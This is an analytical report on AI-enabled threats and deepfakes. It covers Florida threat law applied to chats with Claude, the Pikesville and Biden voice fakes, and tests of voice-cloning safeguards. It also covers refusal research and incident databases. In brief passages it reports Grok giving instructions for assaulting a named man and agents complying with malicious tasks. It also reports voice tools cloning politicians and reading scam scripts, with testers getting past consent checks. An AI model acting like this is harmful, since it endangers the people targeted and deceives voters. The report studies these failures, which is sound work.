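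Florida's legislature has widened the statute several times because the old wording didn't suit the internet. The statute used to cover only threats sent to the target or the target's family. In *Timothy Ryan O'Leary v. State of Florida* (Van Nortwick, 2013), a man had posted threats against a relative and her partner on his Facebook page. A cousin saw the post and showed it to an uncle, who told the two women. The appeals court held that the man had "sent" the threat to all his Facebook friends, and it upheld his conviction. It added that he could have written his thoughts in a private journal instead.

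Another appeals court was less flexible about threats posted on Twitter. A student in Sarasota had posted that he couldn't wait to "shoot up my school". An out-of-state watchdog group found the posts and alerted the police, who told the school. In *J.A.W. v. State* (Khouzam, 2016), the court ruled that he hadn't sent the threat to the school, because other people had passed it on, and suggested that the legislature revisit the law. In 2018, the legislature removed the requirement that threats of mass shootings be sent directly, and in 2021 it did the same for other threats.

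The charge against the woman would probably have failed under the 2016 ruling, because Anthropic passed on her words much as the watchdog group had passed on the student's. A prosecutor has a much better argument under the statute's present wording. She transmitted her messages to a company's computers, where employees could read them, and according to the police some employees did. The statute doesn't require the target to receive the threat or the sender to want anyone to see it.

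A defence lawyer could answer that a chatbot isn't "another person", and that no human reads most conversations with one. The Florida House of Representatives analysis describes the 2021 change as a way to reach people who publicly post threats online. If the law covered any threat that an employee of the service could read, a threat to kill written in a password-protected online diary could bring up to 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Florida also requires its courts to read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour.

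The woman said that she used AI like a "diary", the same word the court used in 2013. The comparison helps her only a little, because the court was describing a diary that other people couldn't open, and Anthropic's reviewers could read what she wrote.

The prosecution seems to have the stronger argument on the wording, since "may be viewed" is broad and the legislature could have written "publicly post" if it meant to cover only public posts. The defence is much stronger on state of mind. A person who sincerely believes that nobody will read a sentence can hardly be disregarding a risk that readers will feel threatened by it. She accepted a privacy policy, but that is weak evidence that she knew about the reviewers, since few people read such policies. It would be stronger evidence if Claude had warned her during the chat that people might see it, or if she had discussed an earlier arrest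 of this kind. A prosecutor might also point to her "last chance" message, which sounds addressed to somebody, though that could have been Claude.

Florida's courts haven't settled what state of mind the prosecution must prove. A February 2023 decision, *T.R.W. v. State*, required proof that the defendant intended a threat or knew that others would see the message as one. *Counterman* then made recklessness the constitutional minimum. Later that year another Florida court declined to choose a standard because the evidence met all of them. In that case, a boy had sent a friend a picture of himself in a skull mask, holding what looked like a gun, with the words "Don't go to school tomorrow". The friend took it as a joke, but police found that the boy kept a notebook with a kill list and had searched online for school shootings. The Florida Department of Law Enforcement tells officers to look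 for such context and make sure they have evidence of at least recklessness.

The choice between requiring recklessness and requiring knowledge could decide the Claude case. Someone may suspect that a company reads chats without knowing that it does, and that suspicion could be enough for recklessness.

As of December 5, 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a private chat with an AI meets the Florida wording. Courts have rejected broader challenges to the statute. In January 2025 an appeals court upheld it against a woman who had texted threats to her victim, and in November the Florida Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The *Appendix to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), from the public defender's office for Florida's Fifteenth Judicial Circuit, sets out her side for the US Supreme Court. Her lawyers argue that the statute has no state-of-mind requirement and isn't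 limited to true threats, so it could cover a candidate who emails supporters that he "will kill" his opponent in the election. They add that it might even cover someone who forwards a bomb threat to the police. The forwarding example is unconvincing, because the statute applies when a person "makes" a threat in the writing, and someone who forwards a threat hasn't made it. The lack of a state-of-mind requirement is a more serious problem, because readers can't tell from the statute that a joke is safe.

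Lawyers will probably also cite two recent decisions about privacy. According to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, Judge Rakoff refused to treat a defendant's conversations with Claude as covered by attorney-client privilege, partly because Anthropic's policy allows disclosure to the authorities. The other decision, the Supreme Court's June ruling in *Chatrie v. United States*, never mentions AI, but Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) argue in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* that it weakens the claim that people give up their privacy by typing into a company's system. Neither decision concerned threats, and the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so it offers little protection when a company contacts the police on its own initiative.

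A federal statute prohibits threats that cross state lines, and a chat with a company in another state could in principle qualify. Federal prosecutors can also overreach in using it. In 2026 a federal judge in Florida dismissed an indictment under that statute against Neda Joudeh, and Law & Crime, a legal news site, treated the case as a sign that prosecutors were mistaking angry speech for true threats.

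### A plea in Pikesville

Dazhon Darien, the athletic director accused of faking his principal's voice, entered an Alford plea in April 2025 instead of going to trial. The plea covered one misdemeanour, disturbing school operations, and he received four months in jail. As part of the agreement, prosecutors dropped the charges of theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness.

In an Alford plea, a defendant accepts a conviction without admitting the crime, usually because the prosecution's evidence would probably persuade a jury. The Supreme Court allowed such pleas in *North Carolina v. Alford* (1970). The sentence and criminal record are the same as after an ordinary guilty plea. A reporter can therefore write that a court convicted Darien, but not that he confessed. No court decided whether making the recording amounted to stalking.

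Maryland's maximum sentence for this offence is six months, so the judge had little room to go above four, even though the fake brought death threats and a police guard to Eric Eiswert's house. The charge also concerns the disruption of the school. The harm to Eiswert mattered more to the stalking charge, which the plea removed, and he has had to seek compensation in a civil suit.

### An acquittal in New Hampshire

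Steve Kramer admitted commissioning the fake Biden call, but a jury acquitted him of every criminal count in June 2025. Each voter suppression count carried up to seven years in prison.

Kramer argued that the voter-suppression law didn't apply to the New Hampshire primary, which he called a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic National Committee hadn't approved its early date. On the charges of impersonating a candidate, his lawyers argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden wasn't a declared candidate in the state. Kramer also repeated in court that he had meant the call as a warning about AI.

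Jurors don't have to explain a verdict, so it is unclear which of these arguments persuaded them. The first depended on an unusual dispute between a party and a state, so a consultant who did the same thing before an ordinary general election couldn't use it. A jury's acquittal doesn't bind any other court, and this one should not be reported as a ruling that fake robocalls are legal.

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, about $626 per call, for displaying someone else's number on caller ID to cause harm. The federal case concerned the false number, not the AI voice, and didn't depend on whether the primary counted. Kramer said after his acquittal that he wouldn't pay. The FCC can't collect the money itself and has to rely on the Justice Department to sue him for it. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that had given many of the calls the highest trust rating, agreed to pay $1 million.

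Three voters who had received the call also sued, along with the League of Women Voters, and a federal court later ordered Kramer to pay them $22,500. The award was much smaller than the fine, but it was for people who had answered the call. Civil plaintiffs don't have to prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt, so such suits are a useful alternative when a criminal case is difficult.

### Fakes that fit older offences badly

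London's police concluded in 2023 that a fake recording of the city's mayor, Sadiq Khan, was not a criminal offence. The clip spread that November, just before Armistice Day, when Britain remembers its war dead. In it, a voice like Khan's dismissed the commemorations and said a pro-Palestinian march planned for the same day should take priority. Khan later said the clip had nearly caused serious disorder.

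Since January 2024 it has been an offence in Britain to send a message that the sender knows is false and intends to cause more than trivial psychological or physical harm. Someone who made a similar clip today to provoke a fight at a march could well be guilty. It would be harder to convict a person who claimed to have meant it as satire, and people who shared it because they believed it would not be guilty.

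In 2026, New York prosecutors charged a former council candidate with forgery, a much older offence. Under New York law, forgery means falsely making or altering a "written instrument" with intent to defraud, deceive or injure someone. That term includes computer data, so the offence isn't limited to signatures on paper, but a court might hesitate to treat every deceptive recording as a written instrument. The charge is only an accusation, so the case doesn't yet show that forgery law works against deepfakes.

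### Rules aimed at AI voices and deepfakes

In February 2024, within three weeks of the Biden call, the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers therefore need consent before using one to call a person's cellphone, even for a political message. The FCC needed no new legislation because the 1991 law already regulated artificial voices.

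Before the 2026 midterms, the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC for an exception that would let it call cellphones with artificial voices, including AI-generated ones, without prior consent. Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026) describes the petition, which the FCC received on August 31. The group's president wanted political speech treated like calls about package deliveries and doctor's appointments. Senator Chuck Schumer warned that campaigns could put lies in their opponents' voices. Waiving the consent requirement would have let an honest candidate's cloned voice reach more phones, but it wouldn't have legalised false caller ID or lies about when to vote. An FCC spokesperson told Reuters that the agency had "zero plans" to act on the petition.

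Many states have passed laws against election deepfakes. These laws typically forbid deceptive deepfakes for a period before an election, require a label, or do both. There are no comparable federal rules for deepfakes in election advertising. Shapanka, in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, notes that the states haven't reached a consensus, which leaves campaigns to work with rules written for other problems.

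Several state laws on election deepfakes have faced First Amendment challenges. California passed two in 2024, and the man who made the parody advertisement with Kamala Harris's cloned voice challenged them. A federal judge struck both down in August 2025, ruling that the ban on deceptive election content violated free speech. The other law, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In September 2026 a federal judge in Montana, Susan Watters, ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking the state's new deepfake law, as Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

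American law protects many false statements, particularly about politics, because officials who could punish them might go after their critics first. A state that restricts speech because of its content has to show that the restriction is necessary and narrow. A ban on "deceptive" deepfakes of candidates can easily cover satire, and a judge will ask why a denial or correction wouldn't be enough. But the Supreme Court suggested in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A law limited to those messages would have a better chance of surviving a court challenge, and it would cover the Biden call but not the fake video of James Talarico.

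The European Union chose to require disclosure of deepfakes rather than ban them. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has required organisations and professionals who publish a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. Companies that supply AI generators must also mark their output so that software can detect it, although EU lawmakers negotiated a short grace period for products already on sale. Obviously satirical or artistic works need only a discreet notice. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

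The duty to disclose doesn't cover someone who uses AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons, so it might not apply to an employee in Europe who faked a principal's voice out of spite. Someone who makes a fake to deceive people is also unlikely to label it. The marking duty is more promising in such cases because it applies to the company whose software made the voice.

### Law, proof and penalties

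The clip of Karen Bass shows why a new deepfake offence wouldn't solve every case. If the clip is fake, she could already sue its maker for defamation. As a public official, she would have to prove that the maker knew the recording was false or had serious doubts about it. That is normally difficult, but it would be easy here because people who fabricate a quotation know it is false. However, nobody has identified a maker. She would have a much weaker case against people who only shared the clip, since they may have believed it, and Section 230 may protect both platforms and users who repost someone else's material.

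Penalties were the weak point in Pikesville, where investigators had excellent evidence but the only conviction was for an offence with a maximum sentence of six months. Maryland could make it a more serious crime to fabricate a recording of someone in order to harm them. In New Hampshire, the $6 million fine was severe enough, but collecting it is harder than imposing it.

The law was inadequate in the Khan case, and perhaps in New Hampshire, where a voter-suppression statute left room to argue about whether a primary was a real election. New Hampshire could close that gap by stating that the statute covers any election the state runs. The amendment would not need to mention AI, because a false message that keeps a voter at home does the same harm whether the voice came from software or an impressionist.

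## What stands in the way of misuse

Most laws on threats and fakes apply only after the material has reached somebody. Before that, a person has to want to make it, write the words, produce a voice or picture, and get it to an audience. The audience then has to believe it, and the maker has to avoid being caught. AI makes some of these steps much easier and hardly affects others.

| Stage | What AI makes cheaper | What it leaves unchanged |
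|---|---|---|
| Motive | Acting on a weak grudge, because it takes less effort | Somebody has to want to frighten or discredit the target |
| Script | Fluent text, translation, many versions of one message | A few sentences were always easy to write |
| Voice or image | A convincing imitation of a particular person | The maker needs a recording or a photo to start from |
| Delivery | Posting from many accounts | Phone lists, carriers and real followers |
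| Belief | Realism and personal detail | Whether the audience finds the content plausible |
| Escape from detection | Hiding the maker's own voice and writing style | Payments, account records and accomplices who talk |

AI usually saves the most effort on the voice or picture, because most people can write a cruel sentence but few can imitate a school principal. The imitations are also hard to recognise. When CSIS asked nearly 1,300 North Americans to separate real from synthetic media, they classified 54% of the audio clips correctly, slightly better than guessing. Older participants did worse than younger ones on audio. However, fooling people doesn't necessarily change their votes.

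### What the New Hampshire call cost

The fake Biden robocall is a good case for comparing the stages because figures exist for most of them. The script cost nothing. Steve Kramer told investigators he wrote it himself and included "malarkey" because it was Biden's catchphrase.

The audio was almost as cheap to make. Paul Carpenter, who made it, told NBC News in a story reprinted by the AI Incident Database that it took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Kramer's side paid him $150, so nearly all of the money went to his help rather than the software.

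The price of the calls is less clear. HuffPost reported that Kramer told NBC News anyone could replicate his call with "a mere $500 investment". If the $500 covered everything, and $150 of it went on the audio, the other $350 paid for 9,581 calls at just under four cents each. But Kramer said he wanted to show how easy such a fake was, so he had a reason to give a low figure.

| Item | Amount | Per call placed |
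|---|---|---|
| Generating the audio | $1 | 0.01 cents |
| Carpenter's fee | $150 | 1.6 cents |
| The whole operation, by Kramer's estimate | $500 | 5.2 cents |
| Damages to three voters | $22,500 | $2.35 |
| Lingo Telecom's settlement | $1 million | $104 |
| The FCC's fine on Kramer | $6 million | $626 |

The FCC based the fine on only some of the calls. An official explained that the agency started with $1,000 for each of 3,000 spoofed calls and doubled the total because the conduct was so egregious, according to CyberScoop. For the damages, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) allowed each voter $500 under the federal robocall law and $2,000 under state election law, then tripled the sum because Kramer had acted knowingly. All three voters had realised that the caller wasn't Biden, and all had voted, but they could still collect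 because the laws don't require the deception to work.

The fine was 12,000 times Kramer's estimate of the cost, which should be enough to deter anyone who expects to pay it. Suppose a consultant thinks there is a one in ten chance of getting caught and, after that, only a one in 100 chance of having to pay. The expected fine is

0.1 × 0.01 × $6,000,000 = $6,000

or 12 times the cost of the calls. Both chances are invented, but they suggest that raising the fine further would achieve less than collecting it.

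Kramer has refused to pay the fine, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. By December 2025 he was also planning to defy the civil court order banning him from similar conduct nationwide, according to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025). He had told investigators, "I believe in my actions and I did them deliberately." Someone who feels that way may not weigh costs and penalties, in which case only a practical obstacle will stop the call.

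### Where somebody could have stopped it

Carpenter's audio was harmless until a company agreed to play it to voters. Kramer had asked Voice Broadcasting for about 25,000 calls, and he sent the company the recording the day before the calls went out. The FCC found that the company, with his permission, added a sentence telling people how to opt out of future calls. Everything before that sentence was in the president's voice, so somebody at the company probably had a chance to hear it and could have asked why a consultant wanted the president to tell Democrats not to vote.

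Lingo should have been the next obstacle, but it gave many of the calls the highest rating for caller ID. It first told the FCC that its equipment had done this inadvertently, and later that a form its customer signed in 2021 was enough verification. The FCC concluded that proper checks on the customer would probably have uncovered the hoax.

That seems a little optimistic. By the FCC's count, Lingo carried 3,978 of the 9,581 calls, or 42%, so most of them could have gone out even if Lingo had blocked its share. (Lingo later gave its own figure of 13,235 calls, which is more than the FCC's total, but the FCC hadn't been able to check it.) The rating also can't establish whose voice is in the recording.

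Starks (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks*, argued that the damage came from combining Biden's voice with a lax carrier. Kramer needed the voice because few people would have listened to him, and he needed the carrier to get it to voters. This is a useful way to think about safeguards, because a failure at one company matters less if the next one does its job.

### Checks at voice-cloning companies

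A voice-cloning company can refuse to copy particular voices, usually those of politicians and celebrities. It can also require proof that the speaker agreed to the cloning, which would protect everyone else too.

The best-known test of the first safeguard is from May 2024. In *Leading AI voice-cloning tools ‘easily manipulated’ to produce convincing election disinformation* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tried to make six tools speak false statements in politicians' voices. The tools produced convincing audio in 193 of 240 tests. Global News reported that each tool faced 40 tests, with the same five statements for each voice, which implies eight voices.

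Speechify and PlayHT failed every test. The Public's Radio's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* reports that Speechify had a policy against cloning people without their consent and PlayHT did not. Having a written policy therefore made no difference to the result.

ElevenLabs did best. About four months after Carpenter used its software to imitate Biden, it blocked the voices of Biden and four other American and British politicians, but it produced 14 convincing clips of European politicians. If it blocked all 25 tests of the first five voices, it failed 14 of the other 15. The block was very effective, but almost only for people on the company's list.

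In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, published a review of consent checks. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* covers Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify, and finds that four of them failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami has the results by company:

| Company | Consent check in early 2025 | Did it hold? | Price of a clone |
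|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A box to tick | No | $5 |
| Lovo | A box to tick | No | Free |
| PlayHT | A box to tick | No | Free |
| Speechify | A box to tick | No | Free |
| Resemble AI | A live recording | No | $1 |
| Descript | A spoken statement of consent | Mostly | Free |

NBC counted five companies with weak safeguards and Consumer Reports counted four. The difference seems to be Resemble AI, which had a technical check that didn't stop the testers.

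ElevenLabs did best in the 2024 test but was among the weaker companies in 2025. Both results can be true, because a company can block clones of the president's voice and still let a user clone a neighbour's. Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it’s me* reports that ElevenLabs, in its response to Consumer Reports, mentioned its blocked voices, customer screening and a voice check. Perhaps the company didn't apply every check to every kind of clone.

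A consent check matters most in a case like Pikesville, where the victim, Eric Eiswert, would not have been on a list of famous voices. Dazhon Darien cloned Eiswert's voice from a private recording. A service that required the speaker to record a statement of consent would have needed Eiswert's cooperation, and that requirement might well have ended the scheme.

Some companies have added safeguards since then. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections*, written for the 2026 elections, describes five. The company screens uploaded samples against its blocked voices. Its voice check compares the sample with a live recording of the user reading a newly generated script. Automated filters look for scams and hate speech, staff can act against users who break the rules, and the company can trace a clip to the account that made it. It has also begun to add watermarks. These measures sound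 sensible, but the company gives no figures on how often the checks work.

In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, asked federal and state officials to investigate Speechify. According to Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared, Speechify now asks users to read a script as well as tick a box, and reserves cloning for paid plans that start at $19 a month. The testers found that neither the script nor the box confirmed consent. They cloned Biden's voice and used it to reproduce the New Hampshire message word for word, two and a half years after the original call.

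The complaint is an accusation by an advocacy group and covers one company. Repeating the Consumer Reports review on all six companies would give a much better idea of whether the industry has improved. Reporters who cite the 2025 results should date them, because at least one company has since changed its checks.

### Models without a company behind them

None of these checks applies to a voice model that someone downloads and runs on their own computer. Safeguards are easier to remove from freely available models, according to CSIS, and there is no company to notice a pattern, close an account, refer a user to the police or answer a subpoena. The same is true of language models that people run themselves, so if ChatGPT refuses to write something, the person may still get it elsewhere.

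Company safeguards still have some use. Darien and Carpenter both used commercial services, presumably because these were easy to use. Records of Darien's use helped the police build their case, and ElevenLabs banned Carpenter's account within days. But people who use downloaded models leave no such records and are harder to catch, so they are probably more common than the solved cases suggest.

### Whether chatbots refuse

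Public evidence is patchy on whether chatbots refuse to write threats, harassment or racist scripts. The most visible failure was in July 2025, when Grok gave instructions for assaulting Will Stancil.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including harassment and fraud. It found leading models surprisingly compliant, even when nobody tried to trick them. But the tasks involve several steps with tools such as email, and newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the overall result doesn't show how often a current chatbot would write a threatening letter.

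There are documented refusals too. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But the same user asked it to edit status reports on a wider network of covert operations. People were evidently running those operations already, so the refusal denied them little more than some help with planning.

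A voice service can also refuse to read a harmful script aloud. The Consumer Federation of America tested Speechify with scripts from known scams, including a false tax demand and a call from a grandchild supposedly in jail. Speechify read all of them aloud. In CCDH's 2024 test, Invideo AI also wrote false speeches for the politicians it was imitating.

In a good test of chatbots, researchers would ask each one for threats against a named person, harassing messages and racist scripts, repeat every request many times, and publish the share refused. They should also include harmless requests that look similar, such as a villain's letter in a crime novel, since a chatbot that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Even a chatbot that refused every harmful request would have a limited effect on short threats and clips, because people can easily write the words themselves.

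### What AI added

Added capability is what AI let someone do that they otherwise couldn't. It should be measured against the best method that person already had, not against doing nothing.

Suppose a scammer calls 1,000 people with a cloned voice and fools 50 of them, when an ordinary voice would have fooled 30. AI added 20 victims, though a news story might attribute all 50 to it. In a real case, nobody can directly observe how many people the ordinary voice would have fooled, so estimates of added capability always involve some guesswork.

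A recent scam in Florida is close to this example. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) describes a voicemail that used the voice of Steve Moser, of the Osceola County sheriff's office, in a scam about fake arrest warrants. Residents of Georgia and Pennsylvania reported similar scams that month, and those reports don't explicitly mention AI. The clone may have made the Florida call more convincing, but the scam evidently works without one.

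Kramer's best alternative to AI was an impersonator. Comedians have imitated presidents for decades, and he already had the script, the voter list and a company to place the calls. People had also used robocalls to suppress votes before cheap voice cloning. Starks cites a 2020 scheme for which the FCC fined John Burkman and Jacob Wohl about $5.1 million. AI gave Kramer a good likeness within 76 minutes on a Saturday morning. He still hired an accomplice, Carpenter, but could have done without one if he had learned to use the software.

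Darien's alternatives were much worse. He could have edited a genuine recording he had of Eiswert, but only by rearranging what Eiswert had said. An impersonator would have had to learn the voice of a little-known school principal and keep the work secret. A typed letter would have been easy to produce, but it wouldn't have had Eiswert's voice. Without AI, Darien would probably have had only a rumour to spread, rather than a recording that Eiswert's own colleagues believed.

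AI usually adds little to a written threat, because people can write one without it. It added more for the harassers who sent Caitlin Roper pictures depicting her death, since few of them could have made those pictures by hand.

### What researchers and companies have found

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, classified about 200 incidents of misuse that the media had reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Most of the common tactics involved imitating people or fabricating evidence, typically to sway opinion, commit fraud or make money. Few cases were technically sophisticated, and most people used easily available features that needed very little expertise.

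This predates most of today's tools, but it is still useful evidence that misuse does not require a skilled attack on an AI system. If ordinary features account for most of the harm, basic checks by the companies that sell them could prevent much of it.

More recent evidence comes from accounts that OpenAI has banned. The company's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) found that malicious users typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. They may also use several AI models at different points in their work, in which case no single company sees the whole operation.

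In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts from Russia that used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel. A chatbot can write an institute's articles in minutes, but they do little for the campaign unless readers take the institute seriously.

AI can help with delivery as well. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social media platforms. This saved them a lot of routine work but didn't give them an audience, which may be why they attached themselves to an influencer who already had one.

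Such reports are biased because OpenAI can describe only the operations it detected on its own service, and it chooses which of them to publish. The reports are good evidence of how some operators work, but a poor basis for estimating how many there are.

### Whether cheap fakes remove an old protection

Some researchers think motive and distribution are the main limits on misuse. Anyone could always invent a quotation, but few people want to, and fewer can get it to a large audience. Evidence from influence campaigns supports this view, as does Kapoor and Narayanan's survey of 2024 election deepfakes. CSIS also found that the use of AI rose sharply in financial fraud, where it had a clear advantage over older methods, but rose less in spreading false stories.

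The opposing view is that cheap, personal and realistic fakes remove a protection ordinary people used to have. Hardly anyone would have hired an impersonator to ruin a school principal or frighten somebody's parents. According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, told a Senate panel in 2023 about a call from his "son", who said in tears that he was in jail after a car accident. Schildhorn was about to send money when his real son phoned. The caller had to reach only Schildhorn, so distributing the fake was no obstacle.

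It is hard to tell how common voice-cloning scams have become. Rahul Sood of Pindrop told Axios that the pace of these scams and the believability of the voices had fundamentally changed, but Pindrop sells protection against them. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. The Federal Trade Commission, which collects these reports, had no separate data on voice cloning at the time of the Axios article, so the increase could have other causes.

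The first view seems right about national politics, where a fake has to compete for attention and millions of people already dislike the target. The second is more convincing for private individuals. Darien needed only one email to start spreading his recording, because the school community cared about its principal. In a workplace or a family, the few people whose opinions matter are also easy to reach.

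Lack of motive also prevents less misuse there. Most people have at least one colleague or former partner who resents them. Few of these people would spend weeks on revenge, but some might spend 20 minutes and $5, though no one has measured how many would.

Professional impressionists could already imitate famous people, so AI has made the most difference to people whose voices nobody used to copy. The safeguard that did best in the tests, a list of blocked voices, covers only famous people. Companies that want to prevent another case like Pikesville should therefore spend their effort on verifying the speaker's consent.

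## How far news reports and incident databases can be used to count cases

Most of what outsiders know about AI threats and fakes comes from news stories and from databases that people or programs compile from those stories. These sources are very useful for finding cases and learning how they happened, but much worse for working out how many there were. The public record can't show, for example, how many people clone a colleague's voice for revenge.

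### How a case enters the record

Suppose a man sends his former girlfriend an AI-generated picture of her death. For the case to reach an incident database through the news, she has to realise that AI made the picture, keep a copy and tell somebody. A journalist has to hear about it and consider it worth a story. Then a database editor or a program has to find the story and classify it as an incident under the database's definition.

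*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path from case to database as a six-stage funnel in which losses compound. If half of the cases got through each stage, only 1.6% (0.5⁶) would reach the database.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three databases into 9,001 incidents and found that the companies involved report fewer than 2% of incidents. Of 3,828 cases of malicious use, 1,706 (45%) had no named organisation behind the AI system. A ranking of voice-cloning companies by number of incidents could therefore leave out a large share of the misuse.

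### How the two main databases work

Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit articles, mostly ones they happened to read, and human editors decide whether each describes a new incident. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, an average of about 40 each. The reading habits of a fairly small group therefore strongly affect what the database contains.

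According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out the events that involve harm from AI and write the entries. The OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
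|---|---|---|
| Who finds a case | Contributors submit articles and editors review them | Software searches a news feed |
| What counts | An alleged harm or near harm in which AI played an important part | A harm that AI led to (an "incident") or an event that could plausibly lead to one (a "hazard") |
| What machines label | Some risk categories | Incident or hazard, title, summary, country and type of harm |
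| How it handles duplicates | Editors attach later stories to the existing entry | Software compares summaries and merges similar events |
| Recent count | 362 incidents in 2025 | 435 incidents in January 2026 alone |

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. This is close to asking whether the AI added capability. Applied strictly, the test would exclude a threatening letter that a chatbot had only polished. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

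The databases can also count the same case differently. The AI Incident Database files a later arrest or lawsuit under the original event. The OECD's software collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events. Software that works this way could count the fake Pikesville recording as three incidents, because the recording came out in January 2024, the arrest followed in April, and the plea came a year after the arrest.

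The OECD reports that the system it used before November 2024 identified the type of harm correctly in only 57% of test cases in its *Event Registry data*. It has since switched to newer language models and is relabelling the old entries, but its description of the new method includes no error rates.

### What the yearly totals show

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* averaged 326 incidents a month over the six months to January 2026, nearly as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Both counts have risen sharply, but the OECD also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

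Some of the growth in recorded incidents comes from how editors spend their time. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026, compared with 108 in Atherton's list for November to January. Of the 25 new entries about political influence, 14 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated media around its election and then searched the local press for older cases. This was good research, but anyone who treated the entries as a representative sample would conclude that Kosovo had more political deepfakes than any other country.

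A database's total can also fall. The OECD's page listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards when its newest entry was dated September 14, 2026, and about 17,048 when its newest entry was dated September 16. The OECD gave no reason for the drop, but merging duplicates or relabelling old entries could cause one.

Even a perfect count wouldn't show whether AI was becoming more dangerous, because more people are using it. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots in the United States responded badly to users who raised suicide or self-harm in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But all conversations on the subject rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about a third.

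### What the entries leave out

The AI Incident Database's entry for the Gemini message, *Incident 845*, has a two-sentence description and two attached news stories. The description doesn't mention the hostile replies that other users got, or that Google hadn't ruled out a deliberate provocation. A researcher who used only the description would miss most of what matters for judging the case.

Entries in the OECD's monitor may not describe a particular case. *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* names one Republican committee but no candidate, video or release date. *AI-Generated Deepfakes Undermine Election Integrity Worldwide* covers the United States, Britain, India and South Africa in one "incident". Atherton and McGregor would generally treat a broad pattern like this as an "issue", which their database keeps separate from incidents. They also tell editors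 that a campaign's synthetic attack image does not qualify as an incident merely because it is misleading, so an advertisement can count in one database and not in the other.

Software can also record an accusation as a fact. In September 2026, 14 parties in Bosnia and Herzegovina accused a rival party of spreading deepfakes of the candidate they supported. The OECD's summary correctly describes this as an accusation. But the machine-written explanation below it is worded as if the use of AI were established and the harm had already happened, so the case counts as an incident. Political parties have an obvious motive to make such accusations, and if a video is genuine, they can also benefit from calling it fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend.

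The same OECD page has two entries dated September 12 about AI company leaders wanting to slow down development. It classifies both as hazards, although they cover much the same news and nobody was harmed. A search that includes hazards would count such statements along with real threats.

Mengesha and colleagues show how much cleaning search results can change a count. They searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. The number of matches rose almost tenfold, from eight for 2024 to 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general trend stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

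### How a video game became AI

In 2023 somebody sent a Florida judge, Jennifer Johnson, a video in which a character resembling her was hacked and shot to death. Hsu (2025) wrote in *A.I. Is Making Death Threats Way More Realistic*, the New York Times article that also told Caitlin Roper's story, that the video was "most likely made using a character customization tool" in the video game Grand Theft Auto 5. Hsu used it as an example of digital threats that had been possible for a few years, then explained that such images were becoming easier to make.

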